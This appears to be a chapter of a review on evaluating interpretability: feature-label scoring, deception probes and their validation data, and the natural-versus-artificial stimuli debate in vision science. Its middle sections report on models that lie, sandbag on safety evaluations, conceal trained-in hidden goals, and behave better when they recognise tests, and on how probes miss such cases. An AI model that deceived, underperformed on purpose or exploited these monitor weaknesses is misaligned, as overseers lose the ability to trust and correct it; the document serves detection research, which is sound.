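Bills's group scored each label by simulation. A language model read the label and a passage and predicted the activation at each token. The label's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Labels for about 1,000 of the neurons scored 0.8 or more, according to Feldhus and Kopf. Two other tests need less compute and use yes-or-no judgments. In detection, the language model judges whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In a generation test, a language model writes new text to fit the label, and researchers check whether the feature activates.

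An invented example shows how much the result depends on the passages. A feature has the label "dates". In a corpus of 100,000 passages, 1,000 mention a date, and the feature is active in 2,000, of which 800 mention a date. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{800}{1000} = 80\% \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{800}{2000} = 40\%$$

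The F1 score combines them as $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53$.

Suppose a judge who applies the label perfectly sees 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and that all the strongest activations come from dates. In a second corpus, of novels, 500 of 100,000 passages mention a date. The feature is active in 1,000 passages, but only 50 of those mention a date.

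| Source of the active passages | Active passages judged correctly | Inactive passages judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range | 50 of 50 | 49.9 of 50 | 100% |
| Whole range | 20 of 50 | 49.9 of 50 | 70% |
| Whole range, in novels | 2.5 of 50 | 49.8 of 50 | 52% |

The feature and its label are the same in every row. Because a random passage rarely mentions a date, the inactive passages contribute almost nothing to the difference, even though precision falls from 80% to 10% in the novels. This kind of detection test mostly measures recall. A generation test measures precision but can't show what else activates the feature.

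### Checking GPT-4's explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words that each explanation covered and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered that text.

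The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. These explanations were among the best, from the top 0.6% of neurons.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because each used only ten passages, five from the top of the neuron's activation range and five chosen at random. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The label's precision could be 50%, but only a random passage containing "2001" would expose the error. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

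Among the 300 neurons, the original score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1. All of these neurons had original scores of at least 0.8, so the score may still be useful for telling good explanations from terrible ones.

### Writing new text to test a label

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used generation tests both to score labels and to improve them. Starting from Neuronpedia's labels, they trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. The model then proposed several labels for each new feature, and another model wrote text to fit each label. The training rewarded labels whose text activated the feature strongly, and used plausible labels as negative examples when their text did not.

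The table gives the final generation scores, out of 100, for the two layers they tested in each model.

| Model | Neuronpedia's default label | Label written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 and 28 | 40 and 49 | 46 and 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 and 28 | 56 and 50 | 58 and 52 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38 and 16 | 44 and 19 | 54 and 27 |

Much of the improvement comes from using a stronger language model to write the labels, but the best label still scored below 60 in every case. The default labels for Gemma 2 9B did far better, at 63 and 70, on a different score, which measures how well a label captures the inputs that activate a feature. A single score for "label quality" can therefore be misleading without a description of the test.

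One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a default label about coding syntax and web development. Text about an HTML button fitted this label but didn't activate the feature at all. A new label named the Dart programming language and several terms from one of its libraries, and text written to match it produced an activation of 135.5. The highest activation previously recorded for the feature was 80.6, so the recorded examples hadn't included its strongest inputs.

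The reward may also encourage labels that are too narrow. It depends on the single strongest activation that a label's text produces, so a label can get a high reward by listing the exact words that activate the feature most strongly, even if it omits everything that activates the feature weakly. A neuron's most exciting image has the same limitation.

### Features and labels in other languages

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), which describes features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, offers some reasons for optimism. The autoencoder was trained only on activity evoked by text, but its features also responded to images. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to general discussion of them and to actual flaws in code. If this is typical, a dictionary trained on discussions of a danger might also detect real instances of it. The paper calls these observations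 very preliminary, and they don't establish how many features generalize this way.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured this across languages using 300 sentences from news, travel and children's texts, in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words. Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the last token.

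The overlap between two sets of features is the number in both divided by the number in at least one. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activates 15 features, the paraphrases share about 8 and the unrelated sentences share 3 or 4. Serbian sentences written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets had an overlap of 0.73. Many features seem to follow meaning across languages, and Karne found the same pattern in smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

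The labels did less well. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. If the labels were right, these features should also have responded to the same sentence in Serbian. But they missed the Serbian versions up to four times as often as reworded English sentences, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They missed the Cyrillic versions up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin ones. Labels from two language models gave the same pattern, so a better labeling model may not solve the problem if it is given the same kind of examples.

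The factor of four is probably too high, as Karne acknowledges, because the reworded English sentence closely resembles one of the sentences used to select the features. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem. Recording only the last token is a more serious weakness, since a feature for violence might respond to a verb in the middle of a Serbian sentence and be inactive by the end. In some of the misses, the feature may therefore have been active earlier in the sentence.

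A feature can also respond consistently across languages without representing anything interesting. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. The most consistent ones responded to the full stop or colon before the answer, words such as "is" that introduce it, and markers of a new step or format. Measuring just before the answer probably favoured such features, but labelling them "reasoning" would still have been wrong in all six languages.

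Other features are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies the language of a text from such features about as accurately as fastText, a standard tool. So if a feature labeled only with a topic does not respond to that topic in Serbian, the fault is in the label, which leaves out the language, and not in the feature.

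### Features on other tasks

Researchers sometimes choose a feature because it separates two kinds of example, rather than by its label, but this choice also depends on the data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize* (2025) selected features that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in one dataset, then tested them on others. Several worked well on a set of equations, but few did on the other sets. Combining features didn't reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

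*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found two features that detected machine-written text fairly generally, while others worked only for certain subjects or models. The features for text from the GPT-3.5 and Bloom families were very sensitive to sentence length, so a feature labeled "written by GPT-3.5" would be responding partly to sentence length.

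The loss across languages can be smaller. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers that used features to detect toxic text did best when trained in the test language, but only moderately worse when trained in English. They may have held up better than single labels do because they used many features at once.

### Random networks with well-labelled features

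Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT look as meaningful as its neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with whole networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels with a fuzzing test.

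In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a different random vector, and scores fell to near chance. A random network still represents the same word consistently, so an autoencoder can find features for individual words, such as one that responded to "trainers" and another to "tasks". A label that names the word can be perfectly accurate and score highly without describing anything the network has learned.

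Heap and colleagues distinguished trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in deeper layers of the trained networks, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their labels well, a difference that an average score does not show.

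Korznikov's group left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly, then judged 50 passages that activated it at various strengths and 50 that didn't. Labels scored 0.90 on average for fully trained autoencoders and 0.88 for a version whose directions had to stay close to random starting points.

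That version was only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues let training move each direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any one direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this model, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore move these directions a long way towards real concepts. In a stricter version, where random weights fixed each feature's activation pattern, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Full training improves labels, but a score near 0.9 isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

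### Interventions and misleading averages

A label can also describe what a feature does. Researchers test this by changing the feature's activation and checking whether the model's output changes as the label implies. Early results for neurons were poor. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation from another prompt. They found no evidence that such neurons carried the concepts in their labels, though one neuron among thousands may have little effect even if its label is right.

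Autoencoder features do better. For example, activating features specific to a language can shift a model's output towards that language. Such a result supports a label more strongly than testing the label on more passages would, because it is a different kind of evidence. But partly random autoencoders can pass some of these tests too. In one test, researchers edit the model's activity so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. On this test, Korznikov's partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

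The average effect of an intervention also depends on the make-up of the dataset. Take prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Half of the prompts name Mary first and half name John first. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 2 in the first order and raises it by 0.5 in the second. With a share $p$ of prompts in the first order, the average drop is

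$$\bar\Delta = 2p - 0.5(1-p)$$

This gives 0.75 for an even mix, 1.5 if 80% of prompts use the first order, and zero if 20% do. A researcher who saw only the 0.75 might conclude that the feature generally helps the model pick the right name, although it helps in only one of the two word orders.

Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activity, can produce the same illusion. When researchers steered a model towards supporting gun rights, its average answer shifted smoothly as they increased the steering strength, but a substantial fraction of individual answers moved the opposite way. Reporting the spread of effects as well as the average would reveal this. It also helps to measure how much of the spread a suspected cause, such as word order, explains. Removing examples until the spread looks small only produces a dataset on which the claim is true.

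## Choosing the data on which an internal safety detector is tested

Some detectors monitor a language model's internal activity for signs of deception, harmful intent or recognition that it is being tested. An auditor who relies on a deception detector, for example, is claiming that it will fire if the model deceives someone in a new conversation and will rarely fire otherwise. The evidence for this claim comes from a validation distribution, the set of inputs on which researchers tested the detector. It supports the claim only if those inputs resemble real use in the ways that affect the detector.

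### A probe trained on contrasting prompts

Most of these detectors are probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations. The simplest kind is another linear-nonlinear model. It takes a token's activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer and computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the detector fires when $p$ passes a threshold.

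*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe for training a deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and under both instructions they insert the same factual statement as if the model had written it. The probe learns to tell from the model's activity which instruction the model received. The researchers ignore the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

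The two instructions differ in whether the model deceives ($d = 1$ if it does, 0 otherwise) and in whether it plays a dishonest character ($r = 1$ if it does, 0 otherwise). In the training data, $d$ and $r$ are always equal, so a score of $w_d d + w_r r$ separates the examples perfectly for any weights that add up to 1. If $w_d = 0.3$ and $w_r = 0.7$, a model that writes a villain's lines in a story scores 0.7, while one that deceives its user without playing a character scores 0.3. Testing on more examples made the same way would not reveal this problem, because $d$ and $r$ would be equal in those too.

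Goldowsky-Dill's probe still did well on very different tests. The area under the curve was above 0.96 for models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, though the probe sometimes fired on completely honest answers. The group also reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the area under the curve, which depends only on how the probe ranks examples.

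### Transfer to other kinds of lie

Four groups have tested detectors on lies or models unlike those used in training. Natarajan and colleagues applied the paired-instruction recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting probe on ten sets of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained probes on numerical representations of a model's text to detect models that deliberately underperform. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies that resulted from fine-tuning.

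| Test | Score on familiar data | Score on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues (area under the curve) | At least 0.993 on nine of ten sets, with a probe trained on each | 0.374 to 0.984, average 0.689, with one probe for all |
| Hopkins and colleagues (area under the curve) | 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Lin and colleagues (recall) | 89%, with text from several models | 2%, with text from one model |
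| Cooney and colleagues (balanced accuracy) | 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies | 0.50 to 0.65 on trained-in lies |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

The 0.374 comes from part of MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked for a fact neutrally, then pressured to say something else. It is worse than guessing, so honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags its truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

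Probes trained on each set did very well on that set, so the model's activity contains something that separates the examples. But the useful direction differs between sets, and it may partly reflect incidental features of how people built each set. Lin's detector had learned which model wrote a text, and it could separate two models' answers even when both were honest. Any group that collects its lies from one source and its truths from another should test whether its detector separates honest answers from the two sources, which is an easy control to run.

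Better training instructions help somewhat. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, the wording of the paired instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The best probe for each of the ten sets averaged 0.797, but they chose those probes by looking at the test results. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721, only slightly better than the original 0.689.

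### Detecting harmful requests

A detector of harmful requests has an easier task, because a person can usually label a request without knowing what the model believes. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for this task on about 4,000 prompts built from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, some reworded in ways absent from training. A plain linear probe had an area under the curve of over 0.999 on the test prompts.

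The researchers had expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to transfer better, since a feature should stand for a real concept and leave out accidental details. But probes with about 20 features fitted the training data well and did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. When the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Testing only on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this loss. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly reports that combining sparse autoencoder probes with simpler methods gives no consistent advantage over the simpler methods alone.

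The autoencoder's features did help the team find unintended differences in the data. One feature responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score depended partly on cleaning that the autoencoder had made possible.

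The team had also avoided rewordings that added many tokens, to save time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and there prompt length mattered a great deal. Except where noted in the table, Kramár and colleagues trained the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

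| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Probe that weights tokens by relevance | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Redesigned probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

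A test with only short prompts would have suggested that the four detectors were similar. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, while the redesigned probe did nearly as well without them. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini. The researchers could redesign the probe because they knew that prompt length would vary in use and had built a test for it.

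### Training on a much wider range of lies

If narrow training data causes the failures, wider data should reduce them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that probes trained on text in several styles reached an average area under the curve of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. But a new style is a smaller change than a new reason to lie. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, combining several kinds of lie in the training data didn't improve detection of the remaining kinds.

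Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide the strongest evidence for wider data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes that can combine activity from many layers and tokens. In nearly all the transcripts, earlier text or common knowledge is enough to show that a statement is false. They tested the probes on AI agents working through long computer tasks, some with instructions to pursue a hidden second task. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best area under the curve was 98.7% in one test environment and 98.0% in another, slightly better than language models that read the agents' actions. Accuracy was still rising with more training data when they had used all of it.

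The detector transferred much better than earlier probes had, but the test conditions still favoured it. The researchers set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself, which guaranteed the 1% false-alarm rate. In one environment they also used a more specific question, about "a hidden side task", because vaguer ones caused false alarms in long episodes. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which question to ask.

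### Auditing models with hidden objectives

A model that follows an instruction to lie may differ internally from one that conceals a goal it acquired in training. To study the second case, researchers build "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a known hidden behaviour and to deny it. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these. One had learned that its user is a woman. It reasoned about the user's gender and chose feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French. But it denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

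The reasoning text and the translation give some evidence that the model holds the belief, whereas fine-tuning could produce the denial without the belief. But this check restricts the sample to models whose beliefs show up in their output. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning. A language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these organisms, while the other three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

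Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the organisms and one of their own. The area under the curve was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two with beliefs about gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at maths. They had left out the reasoning text, so these scores don't come from detecting a confession in it. This is a large improvement on the other paper's near-chance results, but its exact size is unclear because the two papers use different scores and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the clearest lies and denials. The probe also did only about as well as a simple baseline, the probability the model gave to admitting the lie, which had a median score of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe.

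The eighth organism promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt identifies as enterprise customers. When these customers asked about this, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false alarm rate. When free users asked the same question, it caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is working correctly, but the auditor still learns nothing about the goal. A test set has to include the contexts in which the goal is active, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know which contexts those are.

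They explain the 63% in a similar way. The maths organism may not hold the belief while it denies underperforming, and the score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but researchers would also want to believe it if their detector had failed. Without another way to establish whether the organism holds the belief, it is unclear whether the detector or the label is wrong.

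### When does a false statement count as deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem affects nearly all the available examples. They want to detect strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect also causes false beliefs, but without a plan. Telling these two kinds of deception apart in a language model requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which they consider hard at best and possibly not a well-defined question for current models.

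Role play makes it harder to decide which responses are dishonest. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described the agent's ramrod posture and racing pulse. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but an author doesn't deceive readers by writing a liar's dialogue.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. An experimenter who compared this answer with Gemini's usual one would record a lie, although the model may have believed the prompt.

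The labels are also noisy in practice. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their candidate lies, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced the problem by targeting only statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Using another language model as the judge, they estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. Such statements are easier to label, but this approach leaves out misleading statements that are literally true.

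Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that detectors trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones. But they object that nobody can currently check whether they do, and they think a developer would need to check before taking a step as costly as pausing a deployment because a detector fired.

### Models that recognise tests

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written a prompt. AI safety researcher and machine-learning engineer were very common answers for MASK prompts but uncommon for prompts from real applications. Asking the question may make a model more suspicious, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two sets.

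A detector's test results can mislead if the model recognises the deceptive examples as tests more often than the honest ones. Suppose it recognises 90% of the deceptive examples as tests, but only 5% of the honest ones. A probe that responds only to this recognition would appear to catch 90% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In use, it would miss every lie told in a conversation that the model took to be real.

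A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The test will then contain fewer examples of the behaviour that the auditor wants to detect, and a clean result will be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

Developers have begun to use internal activations to study whether models recognise tests, and they report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card of September 2025, Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activity associated with recognising a test. When it suppressed these directions during behavioural tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the tests.

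Such an experiment needs random directions as a control, because suppressing any direction can disturb a model. It also depends on the prompts used to find the directions. Researchers contrast prompts that look like tests with prompts that look real, so a direction might represent contrived writing instead of the model's recognition of a test.

### When deception is rare

Test sets often contain about as many lies as honest answers, but real use almost certainly doesn't. This matters for the same reason that the frog's "bug detector" was more trustworthy in a pond than on a laboratory bench. With a share $q$ of deceptive cases, recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the share of alarms that are right is

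$$\frac{Rq}{Rq + F(1-q)}$$

Take a detector with 95% recall and one million cases:

| Deceptive cases | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 950 | 29,970 | 3% |

The last row allows for a higher false-alarm rate on deployment text than on the test set. This is a realistic concern because one of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on short harmless prompts and 1.72% on long ones.

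The area under the curve hides this problem because it covers all possible thresholds, including ones that would be unusable in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an area of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. Those false-alarm rates are per turn, so if an honest run has 20 turns and the errors are independent, about a third of honest runs would set off at least one false alarm at the 2% setting.

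A detector whose alarms are mostly wrong can still be useful. The one in the second row of the table reduces a million cases to about 11,000 that include 95% of the deceptive ones. If a second detector checked those with the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. Kramár and colleagues do something similar by passing only the cases their probe is uncertain about, roughly 8%, to a language model. This gave a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

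If one case in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. Researchers would need about 3,000 honest examples without a false alarm to be 95% confident of such a low rate, and those examples would have to come from the kind of traffic the detector will monitor.

### What each validation set can support

| Validation set | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
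|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | The detector responds when a model knowingly follows an instruction to say something false | Lies that nobody asked for |
| Role play | The detector separates true from false statements within a story | Whether the model is trying to mislead its actual user |
| Trained-in hidden objectives | The detector can catch concealment that the transcript doesn't reveal | Goals that arise in ordinary training, and contexts where the goal is inactive |
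| Logged real use | The false-alarm rate on that kind of traffic | How much real deception the detector misses |

Instructed lies are easy to produce and label, so they suit early comparisons of detectors. A detector that fails on them isn't worth testing further. Role play is more useful for measuring false alarms than recall, since many people ask models to write fiction and a detector that flags all of it would be unusable. Hidden objectives come closest to what worries safety researchers, but each model organism is a single model with a goal that someone chose, so eight of them are a small sample no matter how many conversations each one produces.

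Logged use is the only one of the four that contains the inputs the detector will face. Kramár and colleagues trained on logged harmless traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. Their attack examples came from experts, who wrote or collected them, or from language models.

Logs can't easily replace those examples. An auditor who reviews only the alarms will never see a missed case, so measuring recall also requires reading conversations that the detector didn't flag. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector with 95% recall would miss 50 cases in a million conversations, and those 50 would be spread among about 989,000 that it didn't flag. The auditor would have to read nearly 20,000 of these, on average, to find one missed case, and would then have to recognise the lie from the text.

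## The argument over natural and artificial stimuli

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* ran back-to-back essays for and against using natural stimuli in vision research. Yang Dan co-wrote the essay in favour, and Nicole Rust co-wrote the one against. A month earlier, both had co-written the review by Carandini and colleagues, which describes the disagreement and concludes that there are valid reasons for both approaches.

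### The case for natural stimuli

Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, call natural stimuli vital for understanding how the brain processes what an animal senses. Combined with parts of the review, the case has three steps:

1. The senses evolved to deal with natural input, so a theory of vision should explain what neurons do with it.
2. Neurons are nonlinear, so their responses to simple patterns don't determine their responses to combinations of those patterns.
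3. Nobody can therefore claim to understand a neuron until a model predicts its responses to natural stimuli.

Both sides accept the point about evolution, but it only helps define what to explain, not which stimuli to use. Nonlinearity is the stronger argument for natural stimuli. If a neuron's response is the product of the strengths of two gratings, a test with single gratings would produce no response. An experimenter with 100 gratings could show all 4,950 pairs for a quarter of a second each in about 20 minutes, but the 161,700 sets of three would take 11 hours. Olshausen's part of the review avoids this search by assuming that the nonlinearities that matter for vision are most likely to appear with stimuli the animal actually encounters.

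That assumption may be right, but a nonlinear neuron's responses to films don't determine its responses to gratings either. Films have the advantage of being much closer to the natural scenes whose effects the experimenter wants to predict.

The review also gives some evidence that experiments with simple patterns had missed something in V1. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing during a film, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. In V1, models miss some bursts and predict others that never happen. Adjusting a cell's sensitivity could correct the size of a predicted burst, but it can't create one where the model's filter gives no output.

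*Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022) makes a similar case for the retina, which has more than 60 types of amacrine cell. These cells connect other retinal neurons, and the function of most types is unknown. According to the review, researchers will probably need natural stimuli to find out what they do. This is plausible because a flashing spot might not engage a cell that, for example, helps the retina cope with eye movements.

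### The case for artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, agree that natural scenes are the right test of a finished model, but they object to using them to build one. Nobody fully understands the statistics of photographs, and properties such as brightness, edges and texture vary together, so an experimenter can't tell which property of a photograph made a neuron fire. An analysis can remove the effects of these correlations if the neuron is simple. Otherwise, the experimenter has to assume what kind of computation the neuron performs, which is what the experiment was meant to discover.

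Rust and Movshon point out that if researchers fit a model containing every known mechanism and it still fails on a film, they can't tell from the film what is missing. To find out, they have to design stimuli that test one possible mechanism at a time.

Rust and Movshon also think that the models tested on films predicted V1 responses poorly because they left out most of what was already known about V1 cells. By 2005, physiologists had used synthetic stimuli to show that these cells can have several filters, adjust their sensitivity to brightness, contrast and timing, adapt to recent stimuli, and respond less when a pattern extends beyond the receptive field. Rust and Movshon therefore reject Olshausen and Field's conclusion that most of V1 remains unexplained.

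Their historical argument is weaker than it looks, because most laboratories had used bars and gratings for 40 years and would naturally have made their discoveries with them. They also say nobody has found V1 responses to natural stimuli that the fuller model fails to capture. But they admit that nobody can fit the fuller model to a single cell, so it had never been properly tested.

Rust and Movshon recommend building a model on artificial stimuli and testing it on natural ones. The best precedent for this comes from outside vision research. In the early 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held a nerve fibre's voltage at fixed levels, which never happens in a living animal, to work out how the fibre produces a spike. They fitted equations to these measurements, then used the equations to calculate the shape of a natural spike, which had played no part in the fitting. Carandini and colleagues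 doubt that anyone could have found the same equations by injecting natural-looking currents.

Even Rust and Movshon accept that natural images may be the best or only way to begin studying a neuron in a higher visual area when researchers have little idea what drives it.

### An experiment for each side

In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (2005), Felsen, Touryan and colleagues found that complex cells were more sensitive to their features in natural images than in random patterns. This supports using natural stimuli, because an experiment with only random patterns would have underestimated how well the cells signal those features in a natural scene. But the researchers needed artificial images to explain the effect.

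The clearest example for the other side comes from object recognition. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested a crude model of V1 on Caltech101, a popular set of 9,144 photographs in 102 categories. The model consisted of 96 oriented filters with simple contrast adjustments. It had no way of recognising an object that moved, turned or changed size, so it should have done badly. With 30 training pictures per category, it got 67% right, matching or beating five leading systems of the time. Guessing would have scored below 1%, and a classifier using raw pixels scored 17%.

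Pinto and colleagues then gave the model a task that looks much easier, telling computer-generated cars from planes. They varied each object's position, size and angle by known amounts. As the variation increased, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Training on about 15 times as many images barely helped.

The photographs had unintentionally made the task easy. People had framed the shots, so objects tended to appear in similar positions, and backgrounds often indicated the category. This is good evidence that a bad model can do well on a test that uses natural images. But it supports controlled stimuli more than artificial ones, because a large set of photographs taken without these biases could also have revealed the model's flaws. Pinto and colleagues make this point too, though they warn that labelling the photographs would take an enormous amount of work.

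In *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019) fitted a model of early vision to people's ratings of distorted photographs. The model predicted the ratings well but made wrong predictions about masking, the effect in which a pattern becomes harder to see against a similar background. Fine stripes, for example, are easier to see on a background of coarse stripes than on one of fine stripes. The photographs contained too few clear examples of masking for the model to learn it.

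Simple striped patterns revealed the error and helped the researchers correct it. The corrected model still did well on the photographs, so the ratings alone gave little reason to choose it over the faulty one.

### What counts as natural

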